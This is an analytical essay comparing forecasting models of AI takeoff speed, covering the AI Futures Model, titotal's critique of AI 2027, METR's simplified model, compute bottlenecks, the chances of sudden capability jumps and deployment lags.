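The two takeoff models are easiest to compare through the project's parameter $b$. This is the time AI's research speed-up takes to double, divided by the time the previous doubling took, when AI does all the research and computing power is held fixed. If $b$ is below 1, progress accelerates by itself.

In the new model, $b$ counts only improvements in taste. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency brings $m$ doublings of taste, so that $T$ is proportional to $S^m$. The growth rate of software is then proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. One doubling of taste takes $1/m$ doublings of software, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{(m-\beta)/m}$. Each doubling therefore takes

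$$b = 2^{\,\beta/m-1}$$

times as long as the last. With Lifland's median values, 0.315 for $\beta$ and 0.248 for $m$, $b$ is 1.2. At the median parameters of the April model it was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 3.2 months when $b$ is 0.7 and 26 months when it is 1.2.

The new simulation can still produce the old answer. In 38% of runs $b$ is below 1, and in 17% it is below 0.7. Most of the change comes from $m$. In April the forecasters inferred the returns to research from their guess about how many years people would need to get from one milestone to the next. In December they estimated $m$ from historical data on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various measures. The new equations required a different input, and the evidence about it was less favourable to a fast takeoff.

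Growing computing power keeps progress going in many runs even when $b$ is above 1. By coincidence, 38% is also the share of runs in which the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes no longer than the April model's median. Very slow takeoffs also became rarer. The old model held chips fixed, so when progress slowed in a run, nothing could speed it up again, and the 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence extended past 2100.

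Fast takeoffs also tend to come early in the new model. Among runs where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have a $b$ below the old median, about twice the share among all runs. This is partly because the modellers linked the parameters for coding and taste, and partly because some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after coding is fully automatic.

### Where five years came from

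The date of the superhuman coder moved as well. The simpler of the two methods that Lifland and Jurkovic used in April extrapolates AI's time horizon, a measure from the research group METR. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the coding tasks that take a skilled person an hour. With median parameters and accelerating growth in the time horizon, this method put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model, also with median parameters, puts it in December 2031. The project breaks down the difference roughly as follows:

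| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Updated parameters, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Diminishing returns to research, and a smaller speed-up from early AI | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

Wider ranges could have allowed for the updated parameters and the slower growth, but the other three years of difference between the models come from things the equations omitted or got wrong. Only 9% of the new model's runs reach a superhuman coder before the old model's median date, compared with half of the old model's runs.

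The forecasters' mistake about diminishing returns was an assumption they hadn't noticed in their old equations, that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. But if improvements get harder to find, and research effort was already growing steadily, doubling that effort speeds up growth only temporarily. Software eventually becomes $2^r$ times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and then grows at the old rate. With Davidson's 2023 estimate of 1.25 for $r$, the one-off gain is a factor of 2.4.

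About half of the reduction in early AI's speed-up came from correcting a bug. At the start of the old simulation, AI made software research 1.1 times as fast, and by the arrival of the superhuman coder it made research 8.5 times as fast. The code filled in the values between by interpolating on a logarithmic scale, so halfway through the speed-up was

$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06$$

Lifland had meant to interpolate only the gain over research without AI, which runs from 0.1 to 7.5. The halfway value should have been

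$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

The old model counted software research as half of AI progress and growth in computing power as the other half. With that split, the faulty curve cuts the time to a superhuman coder to 52% of what it would be without AI's help, and the intended curve to 65%. Over 60 months, roughly the median distance, the difference is about eight months. The forecasters found that fixing the bug in the full simulation delayed the median by nine months.

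The same correction would hardly affect the April takeoff model. The first step would take 0.41 years instead of 0.40, because subtracting one makes little difference when AI already makes research five times as fast.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal found the symptoms of this bug by running the timelines model backwards. The model gave a speed-up of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that researchers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The forecasters had not tried this easy test before they published.

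The AI 2027 forecasters accepted the point in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, 500 dollars each. Correcting all the problems the two had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability that it would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

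titotal's larger complaint was about the shape of the time-horizon curve. In 45% of the runs, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that doubling and all the later ones together take a finite time:

$$\frac{4.5}{1-0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The original simulation drew the first doubling time at random but kept the 10% reduction in each later doubling time fixed in every run. At 5% the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 20% after less than two years. Lifland gave this percentage a range in a later version.

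The forecasters replied that someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily AI's horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. That answers the nanosecond example. They also defended letting the horizon become infinite, since an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has no limit to its time horizon. If such an AI is possible at some finite level of effective compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. They now think they should have given this kind of growth more than 45% of the weight.

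Their argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data almost equally well. One curve became infinite by 2030, while the other reached a time horizon of only a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data. The new model keeps the same type of curve, with a median of 8% instead of 10%, so it still depends on an assumption that the existing measurements can't test.

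Because of this, titotal considered the model too weak to base life decisions on. The forecasters answered that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school makes an implicit guess about AI, and the forecasters think intuition plus a flawed explicit model is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building models, but it gives little support to any particular output. A probability that drops from 55% to 30% after two outsiders read the code needs an error margin at least 25 percentage points wide.

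### Eight parameters instead of 33

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its dates are very sensitive to one of them. METR reports that the number controlling how much easier or harder each time-horizon doubling gets can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 METR published a simplified model with eight parameters, which does without time horizons. Its main equation is

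$$\dot S = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

Here $f$ is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated, $L$ is human labour and $C$ is computing power. As in the Full Takeoff Model, people move to the remaining tasks, so the equation divides by $1-f$. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ are the returns to labour and to computing power. As effective compute grows, $f$ follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

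In the median run, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032. The result depends mostly on how fast improvements get harder to find and how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Having so few inputs lets a reader see why, and makes it easier to think of measurements that would reduce uncertainty about those inputs. For example, a trial of how much AI speeds up programmers gives direct evidence about $f$, whereas inferring $f$ from a time horizon requires several further assumptions.

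METR concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The two models give similar dates, but they are far from independent. METR took its parameter ranges partly from other forecasters' models, and its projection of computing power after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model.

METR acknowledges that the simplified model cannot be used for takeoff, because it has no separate variable for research taste. Its parameter ranges also rule out self-sustaining acceleration. When $f$ is close to 100%, the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to $S^{-v}$, where $v$ is the speed of automation. With labour and computing power fixed, the growth rate of software is then proportional to $S^{\alpha v-\beta}$. In METR's ranges, $\alpha$ is at most 0.35 and $v$ at most 0.67, so their product is at most about 0.23, while $\beta$ is at least 0.3. The exponent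 is therefore negative in every possible run, so progress on fixed hardware always slows down.

A modeller who used this simulation to estimate the chance that software progress accelerates would get zero. In the AI Futures Model, improving taste alone causes acceleration in 38% of runs. The difference comes from a variable that only one of the models has, so sampling either model more thoroughly would not reconcile the figures.

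### Can AI labour replace experiments?

Both models also need an assumption about what happens when AI labour becomes abundant and computing power for experiments does not. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimising company will use $\sigma$% more computing power per worker. The exponent $\rho$ in the equation for experiments is another way to express $\sigma$, since $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$.

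The next table shows how much total research effort grows when labour grows and computing power stays the same, if the two inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

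With an elasticity of 1, extra labour always helps, though by less than in proportion. Below 1, the speed-up from extra labour has a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* puts this ceiling at about 30 for an elasticity of 0.83, even with unlimited numbers of godlike AIs. That is close to the highest initial speed-up that Davidson and Houlden allowed in their simulation, so such a ceiling allows a very fast start but rules out acceleration that continues indefinitely on the same hardware.

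METR sets the elasticity at exactly 1. The AI Futures Model's median is about 0.87, because Lifland found it implausible that unlimited computing power could produce unlimited progress with a fixed staff. METR replies that the choice hardly matters, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period it models. The table supports this up to a point. With 100 times the labour, the result is 10 for an elasticity of 1 and 6 for 0.83, but with a million times the labour, the results are 1,000 and 24. The choice therefore matters in a takeoff model that runs well past full automation.

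*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions under which software progress explodes on fixed hardware. They depend on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor. Let $\lambda$ be the returns to research effort, $\gamma$ the weight of computing power in that effort, and $\beta$ the rate at which improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If the elasticity is above 1, progress explodes when $\lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. If it is exactly 1, $(1-\gamma)\lambda/\beta$ must exceed 1, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. If it is below 1, $\beta$ must be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

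They also tried to measure the elasticity, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to wages, these companies used much more of it per employee. The size of that response implies an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily replace computing power.

But research on larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second analysis, in which they counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company can afford. The price of such experiments has risen even faster than wages, and companies have kept buying them. This analysis gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

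The two estimates come from the same 27 observations but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The second relies most on the weakest data, which concern how companies divide computing power between research and training. Whitfill and Wu had one report of this split, for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Under that assumption the number of large experiments never varies, so the data can't show companies trading experiments for staff. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

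A low elasticity for raw computing power is hard to reconcile with company spending. If labour and computing power were poor substitutes, falling chip prices should have reduced the share of research budgets spent on chips, but that share rose. Counting large experiments instead of raw computing power avoids this problem, because the price of those experiments rose. The dispute is therefore largely about whether researchers can find good algorithms at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help mainly in large training runs. Discovering more of them could require experiments that AI labour can't replace. The article adds that some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and that correcting them makes an explosion more likely.

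Even an elasticity of 1 can be enough to prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of spending on AI research. If computing power stops growing and only labour increases, the returns to research fall to a third of their measured value. Their central estimates of $r$ for three fields of AI then drop from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. The two-thirds figure is partly a guess. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent 700 million dollars on salaries and a billion on research compute in 2024, which makes the share 59%. The highest estimate of $r$ would then be about 0.8, still below 1. But Ho and Whitfill think their measured returns may be too low, because companies also draw on academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly.

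Davidson and Houlden made a similar correction but reduced $r$ by only a quarter. If they had reduced it by two-thirds and kept their other steps, the median would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2. With the same width of distribution, the probability that $r$ starts above 1 would have fallen from 58% to about 21%. A modeller who can't decide between the two corrections could use each in half of the runs, which would give a probability of about 40%. The weights would still be a matter of judgement, but the reader would see that there was a choice.

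Other recent models handle the bottleneck differently or leave it out. Tadepalli's model excludes it, so its 49% chance of acceleration applies only if a shortage of computing power for experiments or training doesn't intervene. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds three inputs to its basic model: data, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI. It also discusses how a shortage of human labour or of computing power for training could hold back progress. The elasticity may not be constant either. Whitfill suggests progress could explode for a while and then fizzle out once the elasticity falls below 1.

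These equations also mostly ignore the time research takes. In the standard equation for research, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes, but experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that models of an intelligence explosion are missing a parameter for the ability to divide research among many AIs and recombine their work.

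Ho and Whitfill propose measuring the compute bottleneck directly, by giving researchers randomly sized computing budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms they find. A second experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. It would need enough computing power for a frontier training run, so very few organisations could carry it out.

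## Allowing for sudden jumps in capability

None of the simulations described so far includes what Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy calls a substantial discontinuity, meaning more than ten years of progress, at previous rates, on one occasion. The simulated 15% chance of a takeoff in under a year is therefore the chance if no such jump occurs. A forecaster who thinks one might occur has to build it into the model or adjust the result afterwards.

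### Steep curves and broken ones

The simulations already include some scenarios that people describe as jumps. In the model, a gap of only 1 OOM, or a rush to put more of the world's chips into one training run, produces a steep but unbroken curve, though either might look like a break to someone following the news. AI that improves AI also produces a steep, unbroken curve. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists this feedback loop among the arguments for a jump, but adds that it is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last.

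The equations leave out other scenarios. A new algorithm might make training 10,000 times as efficient within a month, which would carry AI across a wide gap at once. Developers might also discover a new paradigm, a kind of AI so different that effective compute no longer predicts what it can do. Davidson considered treating evidence for this as evidence for a very narrow gap. In his review, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander objects that a new paradigm might need less compute than today's methods and could arrive at any time, however large training runs are. Or the present paradigm might stop producing better AI well before AI can do everything.

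Davidson and Houlden's smaller model has the same omissions. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* says the model underestimates both tails because it assumes smooth trends, and so allows for neither a radical new paradigm nor the current one running out soon after AI takes over AI research. Thirty years of progress in one year, for example, would take either about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, nearly twice the highest ceiling in the simulation, or a new paradigm, which Davidson and Houlden think is more likely. Because the model leaves out new paradigms, it gives this outcome a probability of zero.

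Davidson's ten-year threshold is also stricter than a takeoff model needs. Effective compute had been growing by about 1 OOM a year, so ten years of progress is about 10 OOMs, more than the widest gap Davidson thought possible. A jump of 4 OOMs would cross the best-guess gap but count as only four years of progress. A model that uses the probability of a ten-year jump therefore leaves out smaller jumps that could end a takeoff just as abruptly.

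### A missing insight

One argument for a jump is that intelligence may be simple. People tend to find a simple technology in a few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step may bring a great deal of progress. As reasons to think intelligence is like this, AI Impacts mentions that evolution seems to have found it fairly quickly, and that the mental moves Go requires may be most of what other intellectual work requires. If nobody has yet had the crucial idea, finding it could cause a jump. But deep learning may already be that idea, in which case the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments.

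AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet big jumps have been rare. The argument depends on intelligence being unusually simple even among inventions, and on simple inventions tending to cause jumps. AI Impacts knew of no strong case for either.

The essay *Foom and Doom 1* challenges the case for smooth takeoff. A smooth takeoff requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove. Its defenders can say of any one ingredient that developers would already have used any easy, large gains from it, leaving something else as the bottleneck, but they can't say this of every ingredient. In the simulations, the slow ingredients are computing power and research effort. That is reasonable for deep learning, where developers have had to scale up both, but a paradigm that needed little of either would remove the constraints that set the pace of progress in the model.

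### Chimpanzees and humans

The most debated argument for sudden jumps compares humans with chimpanzees. The two species are closely related, and the main difference between their brains may be size. Yet only humans have built nuclear weapons and gone to the moon. The ability to change the world seems to have increased enormously somewhere along a fairly short evolutionary path. If AI develops in a similar way, a modest improvement might produce a similar jump in capability.

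Christiano and AI Impacts both answer that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not engineering, and that by this standard early humans may not have been far ahead of other apes. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so an AI with roughly a chimpanzee's general ability would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. AI Impacts also doubts that individual intelligence explains humans' advantage over other apes. Language lets a whole population share its discoveries, so much of that advantage may come from groups.

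Davidson's reviewer adds, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, that primate brains all have much the same design, so a larger one would overtake humans at nearly everything at about the same time. AI has a different design and will probably overtake people in some fields long before others, which spreads its economic effects over time. The reviewer doesn't consider this conclusive, because an AI far ahead in enough fields might make up for its weaknesses elsewhere, much as humans use ingenuity to make up for being slower than cheetahs.

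Davidson tried to adapt the argument to survive Christiano's objection. Suppose evolution had been selecting for speed. It produces cheetahs and falcons, and then by accident it produces humans, who run slowly but go on to build cars and rockets. Speed jumps even though evolution was selecting for it. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* quotes passages in which Davidson takes this as some evidence that a new technique could improve AI by several orders of magnitude in a few months. The evidence seemed two or three times as likely if such a jump is possible, so someone who had given that possibility a 2% chance would raise it to between 4% and 6%. Davidson went no further because the example is imaginary, it is only one case, and evolution works quite differently from a research programme.

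A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* grants that such changes probably existed, but asks whether people would miss them as evolution did. This seems the right question to ask about AI. The chimpanzee comparison supports a sudden jump only if developers overlook a simple, powerful improvement for years and then find it. That has become harder to believe as more people look for improvements, though a large community can still share a blind spot.

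### Uneven skills and thresholds

AI may also improve suddenly at individual tasks while its overall progress is smooth. A self-driving car can't replace a driver until it is good enough at every part of driving. By then it may be far better than people at noticing cyclists, so cycling could become much safer within the few years it takes people to switch. Likewise, the first AI that can completely replace a researcher would already be superhuman at parts of the job.

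AI Impacts replies that people usually adopt machines one skill at a time. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in navigation. The reply fails for skills that a person can't borrow from a machine. A driver, for example, can't combine a computer's reaction speed with human judgement. This exception may matter for AI research, because speed of thought is also hard to borrow, and much of the initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's equations comes from it.

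People differ a lot in skill, and AI will pass them at different times on different tasks, so matching humans may not be a single threshold, even though humans do nearly all of the world's cognitive work. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy notes that AI took decades to go from beginner to champion at chess, Go and checkers. It also notes that this evidence is limited, because a takeoff model needs the skill range of people who are paid to do a job, and AI crossed the range of professional players much faster than the range that includes amateurs.

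A weaker argument for a jump is that once developers have trained one human-level AI, they can run millions of copies and suddenly increase the world's intelligence. Copying would make an existing jump larger, but it is hard to see how it could start one. AI Impacts points out that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to every computer at once, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse.

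### How often other technologies have jumped

If the arguments about AI are inconclusive, history might still provide a base rate for sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends from 21 areas, such as ship size, explosives and chess programs. It extended each trend at its past rate and measured how many years early each new point arrived. For example, suppose a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years. That increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so it counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

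They called a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the trend.

| | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Ten years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 15 |
| A hundred years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row. In a summary of the project, Grace (2020) calculates that a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year. The jumps were rare, but on average they accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

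Some sudden jumps came from thresholds. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly that far without stopping. It crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. An AI that keeps improving at a job could cause a similar jump once it can work unsupervised. Grace thinks people could have predicted one such jump, the intercontinental missile, by noticing that rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds.

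Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half to twice as powerful as TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. AI Impacts suggests that when crossing a technical threshold promises a large reward, people will spend heavily to cross it, and the cost uses up much of the gain. Measures of value should then jump less than technical measures. This is only partly reassuring when modeling AI takeoff, since a developer might pay a great deal for the first copy of a new AI and very little for the next million.

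AI Impacts describes these frequencies as a loose upper bound, because its researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. If a closer look confirmed a third of those as large and robust, which is the essay's guess, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with 32% of the AI Impacts trends. Even 8% is probably too high, according to the essay.

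### Continuity can still be fast

Christiano argued in 2018 that AI progress would be continuous. A worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first, and an AI slightly worse than human-level AI would affect the world nearly as much. Christiano concluded that weaker systems will have transformed the economy before human-level AI arrives, so the last improvement won't change much by itself. By the same reasoning, AI that can improve itself slowly will come before AI that can do so quickly.

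The second step is easier to doubt than the first. If companies can't use AI in a job until it can do most of that job, an AI just below that threshold may have little effect. Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff.

Davidson accepts that progress will probably be continuous but disputes that this makes it slow. Alexander compares it to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but very steep. The simulation supports this point, since it produces takeoffs of under a year without any jumps. If its 74% figure for "slow takeoff" refers to Christiano's own test, about a quarter of the runs fail that test despite progressing smoothly. Even someone who rejects every argument for jumps would therefore still have to plan for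 a very fast takeoff.

Davidson found the specific arguments for discontinuities unconvincing too, but did not rule one out. A footnote in the report for Open Philanthropy tentatively puts the chance of a substantial discontinuity around the human range of capability at about 6%. Davidson's stated forecast gives takeoffs of under a year a higher probability than the simulation does, mainly to allow for such jumps.

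### Adding jumps as a yearly chance

A modeller can include jumps directly by giving each simulated year a small probability $h$ of containing one. If a takeoff would otherwise last $T$ years, the chance that it meets at least one jump is

$$1-(1-h)^T$$

The next table applies this to takeoff lengths from Davidson's main simulation. The 2% rate is only an illustration, and 0.1% is Grace's average for very large jumps in other technologies.

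| Takeoff length without a jump | Percentile | Chance of a jump at 0.1% a year | Chance of a jump at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years | 10th | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2.9 years | 50th | 0.3% | 6% |
| 7.6 years | 80th | 0.8% | 14% |
| 12.5 years | 90th | 1.2% | 22% |
| 28 years | 99th | 2.8% | 43% |

Slow takeoffs leave more time for a jump, so jumps mostly shorten the slow runs. To see the effect on the whole distribution, suppose that any jump completes takeoff at once. A takeoff then lasts longer than $t$ years only if it would have done so anyway and no jump comes first, so

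$$P(\text{longer than } t) = P_{\text{smooth}}(\text{longer than } t) \times (1-h)^t$$

With a 2% chance of a jump each year, the 90th percentile of takeoff length drops from 12.5 years to about 11, and the median from 2.9 to 2.7. The probability of a takeoff in under a year rises only from 15% to about 17%, because most of the jumps in long takeoffs come after the first year.

That small increase depends on counting only jumps that happen during takeoff. A jump could also come earlier, while AI is still below the 20% threshold, and carry it straight to 100%, so that takeoff ended almost as soon as it began. In Davidson's 2023 simulation, the median run reached the 20% threshold in 2038, about 15 years later. At 2% a year, the chance of a jump in those 15 years is 26%. If all such jumps were large enough to reach 100%, the probability of a takeoff in under a year would be about 38% instead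 of 17%. Many would surely be too small, but someone worried about very fast takeoffs still has more reason to study the years before takeoff than takeoff itself.

A fuller model would draw a size for each jump, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and add it to the level of software. A jump of 2 OOMs would take AI halfway across a gap of 4. The modeller must also decide how fast progress continues after a jump. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, 15 had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, progress in AI would often be faster after a jump, and a model that returned to the old speed each time would simulate takeoffs that are too slow.

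A fixed chance of a jump per year implies that jumps come no more often when AI is doing the research at ten times the human pace. If jumps come from research, it may be better to give them a fixed chance per OOM of progress. At 1.5% per OOM, a gap of 4 OOMs has a 6% chance of containing a jump, whether AI crosses it in one year or ten. Slow runs still have more jumps on average because their gaps tend to be wider, but the difference is much smaller than in the table.

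The same method can be used to add stalls, and adding only jumps would correct just one of the two tails that Davidson and Houlden mention. A 2% yearly chance of a stall would interrupt 22% of the takeoffs that would otherwise last 12.5 years. Permanent stalls would also increase the bias from excluding unfinished runs from the percentiles, since they would remove a larger share of the slow runs than of the fast ones. A simulation that allows for stalls should therefore report the share of unfinished runs next to the median.

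### Why the yearly rate is so uncertain

Davidson's 6% estimate is for "around the human range", which could mean takeoff alone or takeoff plus the 15 years before it. Over a median takeoff of 2.9 years, 6% works out at 2.1% a year, close to the illustrative 2%. Over the longer period, it is only 0.3% a year.

Grace's 0.1% has the advantage of coming from data, but it counts only robust jumps of at least a hundred years of progress. Including every jump of ten years or more would multiply the number of jumps by about six. Including jumps as small as four years, enough to cross Davidson's best-guess gap, would raise the number further, but AI Impacts did not measure by how much. On the other hand, the researchers went looking for jumps, which inflates the rate. The rate also depends on the method of averaging. AI Impacts gets about 0.02% for discontinuities when it pools all the years in all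 the trends, because a few trends cover thousands of years with hardly any data.

Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if all ships were on that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Takeoff models predict this sort of acceleration. An advance that looks like a discontinuity on an exponential trend may already be in such a model's forecast, in which case adding a jump for it would count it twice.

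AI's own record is too short to show how likely sudden jumps are. AI Impacts found no jump of ten or more years' progress in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, nor in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network, won the main competition in 2012. But even if jumps had a 2% chance each year, 34 years of chess would have an even chance of showing none. The result also depends on the measure chosen. AI Impacts had heard the claim that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games, was a jump in how many games one system could play, but had not checked the claim or whether anyone had previously tried to improve on that measure.

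### Has recent progress been smooth?

Since 2025, Epoch AI has published a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The *Epoch impact report 2025* says the index uses at least four results for each AI model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. An AI model scores highly if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it.

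According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures, including these two and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Tech Jack Solutions reported that three of the four showed acceleration.

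The most likely cause is a new technique. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. It finds that since the first of them came out in September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Davidson's reviewer had suggested that a new trick of this kind might rapidly push AI "over the finish line", but on the index it led to faster steady progress rather than a sudden jump.

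At the old rate of 8 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would be a jump of 80 points. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-mini, scored about 137 in September 2024, and its larger successor o1 scored about 143 three months later, a gain that would have taken nine months at the old rate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, only 17 points above o1-mini's score 14 months earlier. By then the faster pace had put the frontier about 11 points above the earlier trend, equal to 1.4 years of progress at the old rate.

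An index like this can hide jumps, however. If a model suddenly mastered one kind of task, its scores would rise only on the benchmarks that include that task, and the average would barely change. If the task were a crucial part of AI research, the effect on takeoff could be far larger than the effect on the index. Equal steps on the index also don't necessarily mean equal steps in what AI can do for the economy, because the scale comes from how models compare with one another on tests. Epoch AI analyses the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which treats every doubling as an equal step, even though going from one hour to two may matter much less than going from one month to two.

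Both measures also date a model by its public release, so a jump inside a company could appear on the chart months late, or as several smaller steps if the company released weaker versions first. The estimate of the earlier pace depends partly on index values from before 2023, which Epoch AI advises treating with caution. The size of the acceleration is therefore less certain than the fact that it happened.

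This evidence supports adding changes of pace to a model more clearly than it supports adding leaps. A small change to the simulation would give each year some chance of multiplying the speed of software progress by a random factor, which could be below 1 to represent a stall. If overall progress doubles in speed halfway through what would have been a 2.9-year takeoff, the takeoff lasts 2.2 years. The index recorded one near-doubling in about four years, which would suggest a yearly chance of around 25%, but a rate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low.

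## Allowing for delays in building and deploying AI

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) assumes no deployment lag, which is the delay between AI being able to do a task and actually doing it. It leaves out the time needed to test the AI, get permission to use it, reorganise an office around it and find other work for the people it replaces. It also leaves out part of the work of building AI, such as gathering training data.

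Davidson's simulations measure takeoff by what AI could do, and adding these delays would lengthen most of the simulated takeoffs. If takeoff instead means the period in which AI changes the world, the same delays can shorten it.

### What the model leaves out

The table follows each delay to its effect on Davidson's measure, which runs from the 20% threshold to full automation.

| Missing delay | What it does | Effect on Davidson's measure |
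|---|---|---|
| AI companies take time to use new AI in their own research | AI speeds up research later | Longer |
| The wider economy takes time to use AI | Output, and so investment, grows later | Slightly longer |
| Displaced workers take time to move to other tasks | Fewer people do the tasks AI can't do | Longer |
| Developers have to gather data and build training environments | Better algorithms and more chips are not enough | Longer if data is slow to gather, shorter if it is quick |
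| Companies and regulators test AI before its use | Finished systems wait | Longer if the wait holds up research |

A lag in the wider economy matters least because it affects AI progress mainly through funding. Even if automation raised world economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, it would add only four percentage points to the growth of effective compute, which is about 151% a year at the start of the best-guess takeoff. Losing those four points would lengthen takeoff by less than 3%. Chip factories are an exception because more chips directly allow larger training runs. According to Open Philanthropy's report, long lags are unlikely in chip production or AI research because neither deals with the public, so they face fewer regulations and have no customers who might distrust AI.

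Including data in the model could change the result in either direction. A fuller model would let developers cross the gap with more data and better training environments (simulated settings where an AI practises tasks) as well as more computing power. Rising investment and AI's own help should increase the supply of data, as they do the supply of computing power. But when Davidson wrote, the amount of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years.

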